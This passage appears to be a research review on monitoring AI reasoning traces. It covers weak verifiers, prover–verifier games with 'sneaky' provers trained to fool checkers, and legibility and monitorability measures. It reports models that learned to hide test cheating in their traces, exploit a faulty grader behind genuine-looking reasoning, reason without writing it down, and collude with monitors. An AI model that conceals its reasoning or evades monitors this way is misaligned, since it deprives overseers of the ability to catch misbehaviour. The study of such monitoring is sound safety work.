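These results limit what checking equations can catch, but not what every kind of step-by-step check can catch. A reader who compares 16 × 3 with the story can see that the step makes no sense. That comparison uses elements from the problem as well as the trace, so counting only the elements in the trace would make this error look easy to catch. The share of such failures may differ for current models, since Llama 2 7B solved only 27.8 percent of the test problems.

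Hegde's alternative tests a trace without anyone having to follow its argument. It changes one number in the problem, repeats the trace's calculation with the new number, and compares the result with the model's own answer to the changed problem. When the eggs cost 5 dollars instead of 2, the trace's method gives 205 dollars, but the model answered 450. Of the traces that passed this test, 60.6 percent were correct, compared with 31.6 percent of all traces tested. However, 45.5 percent of correct traces failed, and a trace will pass if the model misreads both versions of the problem in the same way.

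In other traces, the signs of failure are spread out. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, studied logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true together. They compared wrong traces by Llama 3 8B with correct ones by Qwen3 14B on the same puzzles. The wrong traces covered about as many of the conditions as the correct ones, but repeated the same kinds of check and moved on to an answer sooner.

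A program that tracked such patterns flagged 80 percent of Llama 3 8B's wrong traces before the final answer, but only 36 percent of Llama 3 70B's. It may therefore work worst on the stronger models that operators most need to monitor.

### Rewriting a trace as explicit states

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates an ordinary trace into a form closer to a computer program, in which each step lists its premises, its claim and any change in the values the trace tracks. A program runs the calculations. For each inference, a model receives the premises, the rule and the claim, and judges only whether the claim follows. When a check fails, the original model receives a description of the fault and tries again, up to five times.

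This spares the checker from searching the trace, remembering intermediate values and doing most of the arithmetic. A model extracts the facts and constraints from the problem before it is given the trace, to keep the translator from hiding a mistake.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved without VeryTrace and with it.

| Model writing the trace | Competition mathematics | Planning a robot's route | Family relationships |
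|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 3.3 → 26.7 | 8.7 → 36.3 | 36.7 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Next, standard | 53.3 → 80.0 | 40.0 → 78.0 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 83.3 → 90.0 | 60.3 → 89.3 | 36.0 → 70.0 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, did all the translating and checking. Llama therefore got feedback from a much stronger model, which is the reverse of weak monitoring. The last row is a better test because the same model wrote and checked the traces. The gain there was two problems out of 30 in mathematics, but it was substantial in planning.

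Replacing the program's checks with a model's judgement lowered the mathematics score from 90.0 to 83.3 percent, which is also the score without VeryTrace. On the largest planning problems, the same change lowered the score from 82 to 77 percent. Much of the benefit in mathematics may therefore come from having a program do the calculations, which would help a weak monitor too. Nobody has tested whether a small model could do the translation or judge the remaining inferences.

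Formal checks also miss errors of interpretation. *Theoria* (2026) gives the example of a checker that starts by treating "at most" as "at least", after which every step can follow correctly from the wrong problem. Likewise, a program would confirm the arithmetic in the faulty ticket trace, since 10 percent of 120 is 12, but someone would still have to notice that the tax should apply to 90.

### Verifier size and trace length

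Traces of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are a harder test. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in agents' work on programming, computer use and science, then asked six leading models to find it. The highest success rates were 26.8 percent on programming runs and 32.3 percent on computer-use runs, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

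The models did worse on longer runs. Some of this decline would be expected even if load had no effect, because a step picked at random has a one in 20 chance of being the right answer in a run of 20 steps and a one in 200 chance in a run of 200. The decline may be weak evidence about load unless researchers adjust for the number of possible answers.

Length may matter differently when models judge whether a whole run succeeded. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that models judged longer web and computer tasks more accurately than shorter ones. Perhaps long runs fail in more obvious ways, such as the agent getting stuck. Judges weaker than the agent did worse because they were more inclined to approve its work.

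Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, to find mistakes. It beat the much larger judges, including on scientific tasks when it had been trained only on programming and computer use. If the judges had failed because the runs overloaded them, a far smaller model should have failed too. The knowledge account fits better, since training can teach a model what mistakes look like.

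Part of Scout's advantage may come from learning the annotators' specific definition of a mistake. A step counted as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from every route to success. Even so, Scout's results suggest that training can make a small monitor much better at finding errors without making the traces simpler.

### Steps that look important

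A monitor with a limited budget might try to save effort by checking only the important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can recognise them. They measured a step's importance as

importance = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance just before it.

They estimated these chances by having the model continue 50 times from each point. A step counted as important if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 3 percent of steps in the main test met this threshold.

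A sentence's wording can be a poor guide to how much it affects the final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. The second time, it found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

Models without special training were bad at picking out the important steps. The best of them, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the estimates would allow on a measure combining precision and recall. Training helped, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues found that, of the 0.5 percent of steps that the better trained models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were important in wrong solutions and only 8 to 16 percent in correct ones.

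The better result on wrong solutions is encouraging for monitoring, but it may be partly because the important step in those solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. A monitor that flags that step has not found the reasoning error behind it.

A step can also be necessary to the argument without being important in this sense. If a model would always work out the discount correctly, writing it down does not change the model's chance of success, but a mistake there would still make the total wrong. A monitor that skipped such steps could miss an error that makes the answer wrong.

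## Training models to write traces that weak verifiers can check

Researchers can also train a strong model by rewarding it for text that a weaker model can use or verify, then see how the strong model's writing changes. If cognitive load theory describes weak verifiers well, this training should favour traces with full steps, few premises per step and little repetition. The studies rarely measured these features, so much of the comparison with the theory depends on a few samples printed in the papers.

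### The prover–verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began this work on language models' written solutions in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapting a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores them. Depending on its instructions, the prover must get the verifier to accept either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role).

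Each round has two stages, and both models start each round from their original weights:

1. The verifier trains on solutions by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds, half of them correct. It learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes many solutions and the training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely.

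Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover's reward is

- V, if V is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky),
- −V, if V is positive and the solution does not fit the role,
- −1, if V is zero or negative.

A derivation counts as "correct" here if its final answer is right, even if some of its steps are wrong. The verifier therefore learns to predict right answers, which is not quite the same as finding wrong steps.

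A simpler reward that put the role first worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, and a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier therefore learned to recognise the styles rather than the errors. With the reward above, the same kind of classifier performed close to chance by the last round.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to a problem about people's ages gave its answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly. This fits the idea that only a weak reader forces a writer to be clear. But a sneaky prover can also more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size,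 which makes it harder for the verifier to improve.

### Time-limited human judges

Kirchner and colleagues then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. People were slower and less accurate at judging solutions from a model trained only to get right answers than at judging the original model's. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy and speed both improved from round to round. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, although it solved many more problems.

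Training a model to write for a small verifier also produced text that people could check, but the game mainly preserved legibility that the original model already had. The familiarity account could explain why people were good at judging solutions in that model's style, since it had trained on human-written mathematics. The time limit also matters, because someone with 45 seconds may not finish a long solution even if each step is easy.

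Sneaky solutions that fool small verifiers may also fool people, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a pilot study with ten judges, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. However, the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### A solver and a translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60 percent compared with 80, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting one model reason in any form and having a second model turn the result into a readable proof.

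Kim and Lee built such a system:

1. They train a solver only to get right answers, and then stop changing it.
2. The solver writes 16 solutions to each problem.
3. A translator rewrites these solutions. In its faithful role it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role it also receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one.
4. A small verifier learns to tell whether the final answer of a translation is correct.
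5. The translator trains to get higher scores from the verifier while keeping to its role, and the last two stages repeat for eight rounds.

They prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translator then chooses its best response. The game is in equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when three conditions hold: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts its translations whenever the answer is correct, and the verifier gives no credit to any text with a wrong answer.

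The theorem does not require the translation to be easy to read. Its proof assumes that there is a verifier that classifies every solution perfectly. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet this condition without any translation. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the game produces text that is clear to a weak verifier.

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B as both solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

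| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy disappears mostly because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer, which it kept 99.8 percent of the time. The gap between the two games may also be overstated, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof and its training stopped at the fourth round.

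The experiment gives much less evidence that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had improved. But Kim and Lee did not test people or compare how well a separate monitor judged solutions before and after translation.

The reward also always penalises a fairly convincing translation of a wrong answer less than an unconvincing one, even though subtracting the verifier's score is meant to do the opposite. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores at or below the average of its group of four loses 2 points. One that scores above average loses its standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four.

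### Reasoning that another model can continue

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned something close to transfer utility into a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model writes a solution, the training program cuts it off at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of its length, and a 3-billion-parameter model continues from there. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting,

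reward = 0.1 × (1 if the writer's own answer is right) + 1 × (1 if the smaller model's answer is right).

The table shows the writer's average accuracy, in percent. The last row is a separate run with two Llama models.

| Test | Before training | Trained for correctness | Trained for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
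| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with ordinary training, the Qwen model lost no accuracy and the Llama model lost 5 points, though the Llama model's majority vote over 64 answers was better, at 63.4 percent compared with 59.8. Late in ordinary training, the Qwen model's accuracy stayed stable, but its partial solutions became less useful to the smaller model. This agrees with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that rewarding only right answers makes solutions harder for others to use.

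A writer can exploit the transfer reward by stating its answer in the first 30 percent of a solution, because the smaller model can then copy that answer wherever the solution is cut. Lee and colleagues do not report checking for such copying, though Roytburg and colleagues do.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when three other models, called listeners, continued from parts of its trace and reached the same answer as it did, right or wrong. This reward alone lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points in one model and 2.2 in another. Adding a reward for correctness did not work well because the two rewards conflicted. A second stage of training that adjusted only the final answers did work, and it resembles the separation of solver and translator. The listeners were about as strong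 as the model that wrote the trace, however, so the result is limited evidence about weak monitors.

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) penalized surprise more directly. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher model sees a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Its reward rises if the explanation makes the solution likely under a student model, and falls if the student model gives the explanation's words a low probability. The penalty counts the most surprising word as well as the average, so one large leap lowers the reward even among many easy steps.

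Student models trained on these explanations averaged 49.5 percent on three hard tests, compared with 46.6 percent for those trained on edited traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. A student model would give low probability to a leap that combines many unstated facts, but also to an unusual phrase, so the reward does not separate the load account from the familiarity account. Like other distillation results, this one is weak evidence about monitors.

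### More information or more text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, distinguish three ways in which monitoring can fail: the trace lacks the information, the trace contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor misjudges a clear trace. They address the first by rewarding traces that are informative about what the model then does. For each prompt the model writes several traces and outputs, and

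reward = [log p(output given its own trace) − log (average p(output given each trace))] ÷ length of output.

A trace gets a high reward if it makes its own output much more likely than the other traces would. No monitor is involved, so the model does not learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

In one experiment, researchers started with a programming model that had learned to cheat on visible tests and hide the cheating in its trace. As a control, they trained another copy just to write longer traces.

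| Model | Tokens per trace | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 53 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for length | 233 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Rewarded for information | 237 | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Quadrupling the length of the traces hardly helped the monitor, while traces of the same length with more information helped a lot. This is good evidence for the missing-information account in a case where a model has learned to conceal something. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model rewarded for information also cheated much less often (27 percent of the time, down from 86), and the remaining cheating may have been easier to spot.

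On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the information reward made traces about a tenth shorter, but a small monitor, GPT-4.1-nano, got better at predicting from partial traces whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.70. Rewarding length instead lowered accuracy to 0.53. The length reward worked nearly as well as the information reward only when the model had earlier learned to write compressed traces, presumably because the extra text restored steps that compression had removed.

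### What the trained text looks like

| Training | Length | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Longer | Solves each problem in several ways, then becomes unintelligible |
| Prover–verifier game | Not reported | Stays coherent and well structured |
| Solver and translator | Shorter | More structured |
| Transfer to a smaller model | Not reported | One example only |
| Agreement among listeners | Shorter | More direct, rated more legible |

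Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Lee and colleagues do not report the number of steps, premises per step or restated values, which are the counts that would test the load account. The shorter texts are consistent with the redundancy effect, but the samples show why length alone is weak evidence.

In one of Kim and Lee's problems, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. The untrained translator takes five steps, mentions the 42 in four of them, and ends with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes only that yesterday's number was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gives the answer, 168. This removes the repetition, in line with the redundancy effect, but also leaves out the addition of 42 and 126.

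The trained sneaky translator's version gives the answer as 126. It has the same two calculations, so a verifier can't use the steps to tell the two versions apart. The verifier has to recognize from the words "in total" that it must add, then do the addition itself, which is the work that full steps should spare it. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters can probably add 42 and 126, so training did little to reward keeping the addition step. A reader who couldn't add them would be worse off without it. One sample can't show how often such steps are left out.

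A sneaky solution from Kirchner and colleagues' fourth round has the opposite problem. Two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs 50 dollars. The solution restates each quantity before using it and does one calculation at a time. But it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it ends up with four gallons instead of three, and 100 dollars per person instead of 75.

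This error should be easy to find judging by the element count, because checking the step takes two numbers and their quotient, all on the same line. The verifier still gave the solution a high score. It may have been bad at division, which would fit the knowledge account.

The example from Lee and colleagues doesn't favour full steps either. The model trained only for correctness solves the problem in seven numbered steps, while the one trained for transfer writes continuous prose. Both reach the right answer, but the numbered solution brings back variables it had already replaced.

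Even reliable counts would be hard to interpret in the prover–verifier games, because the verifier changes along with the text. If the verifier catches more errors in later rounds, the text may have become easier to check, or the verifier may have learned to recognize errors, as the small verifier Scout did with agents' mistakes.

### What a translation leaves out

A translation may prove an answer well without accurately recording how the solver found it. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depends only on whether the final answer is the same. The translator could repair a faulty argument, or replace it entirely, without losing any reward.

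Suppose the solver in the ticket problem finds the answer, 99 dollars, in a leaked answer key and records this in its trace. The translator could still produce the five correct lines of arithmetic, ending in 99. A monitor that read only the translation would correctly accept the answer but would have no evidence that the solver had cheated.

Translations therefore suit a monitor that checks answers, but a monitor that looks for misbehaviour also needs the original trace. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training the original reasoning to look legible could teach a model to hide its intentions. Using a separate model for translation weakens that incentive, because the solver isn't rewarded for clarity.

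The original trace may not show how the model reached its answer either. In tests of nine open models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model seemed to settle on its answer internally with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing reasoning after it had settled. A translator that cut this surplus reasoning would help someone checking the proof, but it could not recover a decision missing from the trace.

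### An experiment that would isolate load

Training changes a trace's length, wording and content together, and often changes the verifier too. To isolate the effect of cognitive load, researchers would have to write versions of the same trace that differ in only one feature and give them all to the same untrained monitors.

Researchers could store each solution as a list of steps with explicit premises, as Zhong and colleagues' VeryTrace does, and use a simple program to print it in different ways. They would use a program because a language model might correct an error or add a hint while rewriting, without anyone noticing. Half the solutions would contain one planted error, the same in every version.

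| Feature | Two versions to compare | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Premises per step | One long calculation, or several short ones | Facts and length |
| Distance | A premise one line before its use, or thirty lines before | Every sentence |
| Repetition | Five repeated results, or five neutral sentences | Steps and length |

The first comparison needs care, because a version that skips steps may also remove the error from the page. The ticket mistake could appear in a single line as

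(3 × 40 × 0.75) + (0.10 × 3 × 40) = 102.

The wrong tax base is still visible, but a checker has to work through the discount, tax and total together. Neutral padding would make this version as long as the one with separate lines, much as Anwar and colleagues matched the length of their control. The version with separate lines would still give more information because it states the intermediate values, but any reader who can do the arithmetic can work those out from this version.

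At least three monitors should come from one model family and differ mainly in size. The problems should be near the limit of what the smallest monitor can check. Each monitor would judge every version twice, once immediately and once after reasoning at length. A much stronger model, given plenty of time, should find nearly every error in every version. If it didn't, the rewriting would have removed something needed to check the trace.

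Researchers would also record each version's perplexity for each monitor and repeat part of the test with the relevant facts and formulas listed in the prompt. The results would support the load account if shorter calculations helped smaller monitors more than larger ones, if that difference shrank when monitors could reason first, and if neither perplexity nor gaps in the monitors' knowledge explained it.

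The experiment would need to be fairly large, because the main prediction concerns a difference between two differences. If monitors catch around 65 percent of errors, and we treat the four results as independent, the margin of error on that comparison is about 9 percentage points with 400 faulty traces and 6 with 1,000. Using the same traces for every monitor should narrow it somewhat.

A positive result would also give developers a specific training target. They could reward a translator for using few premises per step, then test its output on monitors from model families not used in training. If those monitors also caught more errors, the improvement could not come from a style specific to the translator and its own verifier.

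## Monitoring studies of frontier models

Monitors of the largest models mostly look for misbehaviour, or for influences the model doesn't mention, rather than for wrong steps in a proof. For example, a monitor may have to decide whether a model cheated on a coding test, or whether it chose option B because a note in the prompt suggested it. The monitor can miss the evidence because the trace is confusing, or because the trace is clear but never mentions the note.

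### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention: researchers change something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor looks for evidence in the trace that the change affected the model's behaviour.
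- Process: experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property: researchers can measure something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

Process evaluations come closest to checking a derivation, because the monitor has to follow the solution. In the other two types of evaluation, the monitor may need only one revealing sentence.

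OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², for which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula

g-mean² = recall × specificity.

A monitor with a recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.875 scores about 0.66. A monitor that flags nothing scores zero, and one that flags half the traces at random scores 0.25.

Scores for interventions need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 30 percent of runs without the hint and 80 percent with it. The hint's effect is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, so it accounts for only 50/80, or about 63 percent, of the hinted answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI's score for interventions uses this ratio.

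With only 30 runs of each kind, a hint that has no effect will seem to have one nearly half the time. The monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues traced one apparent drop in monitorability late in training to this noise. They now use 60 percent of the runs to decide whether a hint has an effect and the rest to calculate the score.

### Longer traces

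OpenAI found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. This is better evidence about length than the correlation between length and transfer utility, because OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of the same model instead of comparing different models.

The redundancy effect suggests that extra text would make traces somewhat harder to check, but a model may simply have more chances to reveal something in a longer trace. If a model had a 10 percent chance of mentioning a hint in each 1,000 tokens it wrote, it would mention the hint in 10 percent of 1,000-token traces and 41 percent of 5,000-token traces. Even if the longer traces were harder to search, a monitor would catch more cases in them unless it missed about three quarters of the mentions.

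If this explanation is right, longer traces help because of what the extra text contains. This fits the earlier experiment, in which longer traces hardly helped a monitor unless they also contained more information.

Monitorability can also change when length doesn't. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass text through the same layers several times before writing each token. Increasing the passes from four to eight left trace length fairly stable for most tasks. Changes in length were not significantly correlated with changes in monitorability (0.25 and 0.17 in two analyses).

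### Smaller models that write more

OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and used the same problems for reinforcement learning on each. A smaller model reasoning at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to answer and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

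A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This fits the missing-information account, but the load account could also explain the result. A small model may be unable to combine many facts in one step, so it may write steps small enough for a weak monitor to follow.

A much stronger monitor would help separate these explanations, because it should check both models' traces about equally well unless the larger model had left out evidence. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain.

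### More computation for the monitor

OpenAI compared monitors by having many models judge GPT-5 Thinking. More capable models were generally better monitors, and monitors that reason before answering did better when they could reason longer. In a test with another model, o4-mini, extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the trace than when it saw only the actions and answer.

A monitor can't recover evidence missing from a trace by reasoning longer. The larger gain from reading the trace with longer reasoning therefore suggests that quick monitors made some of their mistakes by failing to use information that was there.

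The gain is also evidence against the idea that a fixed capacity determines which traces a monitor can check. It is still compatible with a limit on how much the monitor can combine at once, because a monitor that reasons at length can write out intermediate results, just as someone with a pencil can multiply numbers too long to multiply mentally.

But the gain doesn't show that monitors have such a limit. Longer reasoning also lets a monitor recall a relevant fact or reconsider its first verdict. OpenAI's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changed the monitor's effort but not the layout.

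### Scores for legibility and coverage

A low g-mean² doesn't show whether a trace lacked the evidence or was hard to read. Emmons and colleagues separate these two problems by having a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A trace gets 0 for legibility if it is gibberish or in a different language from the prompt, and 0 for coverage if it contains none of the necessary steps.

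A complete proof in a language the user can't read could therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Emmons and colleagues rate only correct answers to difficult problems. The trace for an easy problem may be an explanation made up afterwards, and the trace for a failed one may be confusing because the model's reasoning was confused.

In one of two checks on the ratings, the researchers took a good solution to a chemistry problem and damaged it by hand. Some versions had increasingly flowery or nonsensical language, and others had more and more of the derivation removed. The researchers revised the rating instructions until the ratings matched the scores they expected, so the match is not an independent test.

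The second check applied automatic changes to new traces. To reduce legibility, Emmons and colleagues encoded the text, translated it into an invented language or replaced words with nonsense. Legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less. To reduce coverage, they removed paragraphs or an important step. Coverage scores fell, while legibility often stayed high.

They then rated five models' own traces. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

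| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Developers can use these scores to detect when a model starts writing gibberish or leaving out most of its reasoning. The scores are less useful for predicting what a weak monitor can follow. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 both score above 99 percent for legibility, yet in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, small models did much better with DeepSeek-R1's traces. The problems were different, but two nearly perfect scores leave little room to show such a gap.

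The checks also used severely damaged traces, whereas cognitive load theory concerns milder differences, such as a premise thirty lines from where it is used. The scale is not meant to penalise long traces or abandoned attempts, so it can't measure the redundancy effect well, although the rater sometimes deducted points from traces it called "repetitive and circular".

Coverage also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that omits 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication. A monitor that can supply that step can still follow the calculation. A trace can therefore be complete for a strong monitor but incomplete for a weak one, much as element interactivity differs between an expert and a novice.

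### Information gap and elicitation error

The group that rewarded models for informative traces has also worked out mathematically how a monitor can fall short. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start with a perfect monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether the output cheats. Reading the trace as well as the prompt can raise the perfect monitor's accuracy by at most

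√(2 × I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the amount of information that the trace gives about the property beyond what the prompt gives. If this is zero, reading the trace can't help. Rewriting the trace can't help either, unless the rewriter knows something that is in neither the prompt nor the trace.

A real monitor may do worse than the perfect one. Anwar and colleagues treat it as working in two stages, first predicting the output from the trace and then judging whether that output has the property. Each stage has its own error:

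- information gap = average of KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z)),
- elicitation error = average of KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O)).

Here π gives the model's true probabilities for its outputs and q gives the monitor's estimates of them. Similarly, g is the correct judgement of an output and v is the monitor's judgement. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they are the same. The monitor's loss of accuracy compared with the perfect monitor is at most

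√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

Suppose a trace makes it 90 percent likely that the model will cheat, but the monitor estimates 60 percent. If the monitor can recognise cheating perfectly, its elicitation error is zero and its information gap on this trace is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The formula then allows a loss of up to about 67 percentage points, but the actual loss is zero because both monitors would judge cheating more likely than not. So small errors guarantee good monitoring, but monitoring can still be good when errors are large.

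The information gap measures how poorly the monitor uses the information in the trace. Despite its name, it does not measure what the trace leaves out. Missing information instead lowers the limit on what even a perfect monitor could gain from the trace.

Cognitive load could increase either the information gap or the elicitation error, but the layout of the trace directly affects only the information gap. Scattered premises could make it harder for a monitor to work out what the model will do. The elicitation error depends on how well the monitor would judge an output it already knew, so its formula does not include the trace. A long, tangled program might still overload the monitor, but rearranging the trace would not make the program easier to judge.

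Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and suggest reducing it with more capable monitors or more computation. If they are right, improving the monitor may help more than making the layout clearer. However, some of their examples don't fit the formulas neatly. They count a monitor's distraction by a misleading justification as an elicitation error, although the monitor may also have misread the trace. Most monitors also give a verdict directly, so it can be hard to tell at which stage a mistake occurred.

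A model that monitors itself has no information gap, because the probabilities it needs to predict are its own. A copy of the model could therefore read a trace in a private code better than a weaker monitor could, but it might also help to conceal misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists weak monitors and collusion between monitor and model among the reasons a monitor may fail to catch harm.

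In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the traces had more room to improve in content than in readability. Rewarding informative traces substantially raised coverage, while legibility stayed close to its maximum. In one experiment, a model solved mathematics problems under a faulty grading system that accepted any negative number as correct. When the researchers also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, it learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the fault, so a monitor could follow every line and still miss the cheating.

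### Unwritten reasoning

Monitoring reasoning traces works only if models have to write down at least some of their reasoning. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but had to write out their reasoning when a hint took real computation to use.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes two small models that sometimes gave a hinted answer only if they could reason in writing first. Even in these cases, monitorability was imperfect. A clearer trace might help a monitor, but only if it mentions the hint the model used.

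Models are also getting better at solving hard problems without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

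OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a trace. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its trace contains.

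The finding about reinforcement learning does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's earlier study, which found no meaningful loss of monitorability in two large training runs. The earlier study measured how well monitors performed, while the later one measured abilities that could make monitoring harder, which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes trace monitoring as substantially less effective for GPT-6 Astra than for the earlier Sol.

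A monitor cannot check reasoning that the trace leaves out, however well the trace is presented. It can still solve the problem itself and confirm the answer, but if the model used a leaked answer key without mentioning it, a better layout would not reveal that.

Asking a model follow-up questions may help monitors. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with its original trace still in view. Monitors did better when they could also read the trace the model wrote while answering the follow-up, and better still when OpenAI repeated the question. The benefit was larger for models that had reasoned at low effort. This suggests that the follow-ups helped mainly by adding missing information, since clutter should be a bigger problem in the longer traces that models write at high effort.

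Monitors gained less when they saw the model's answer to the follow-up without its new trace. The method therefore still depends on what the model writes while reasoning, and may become less reliable as models gain more control over their traces.
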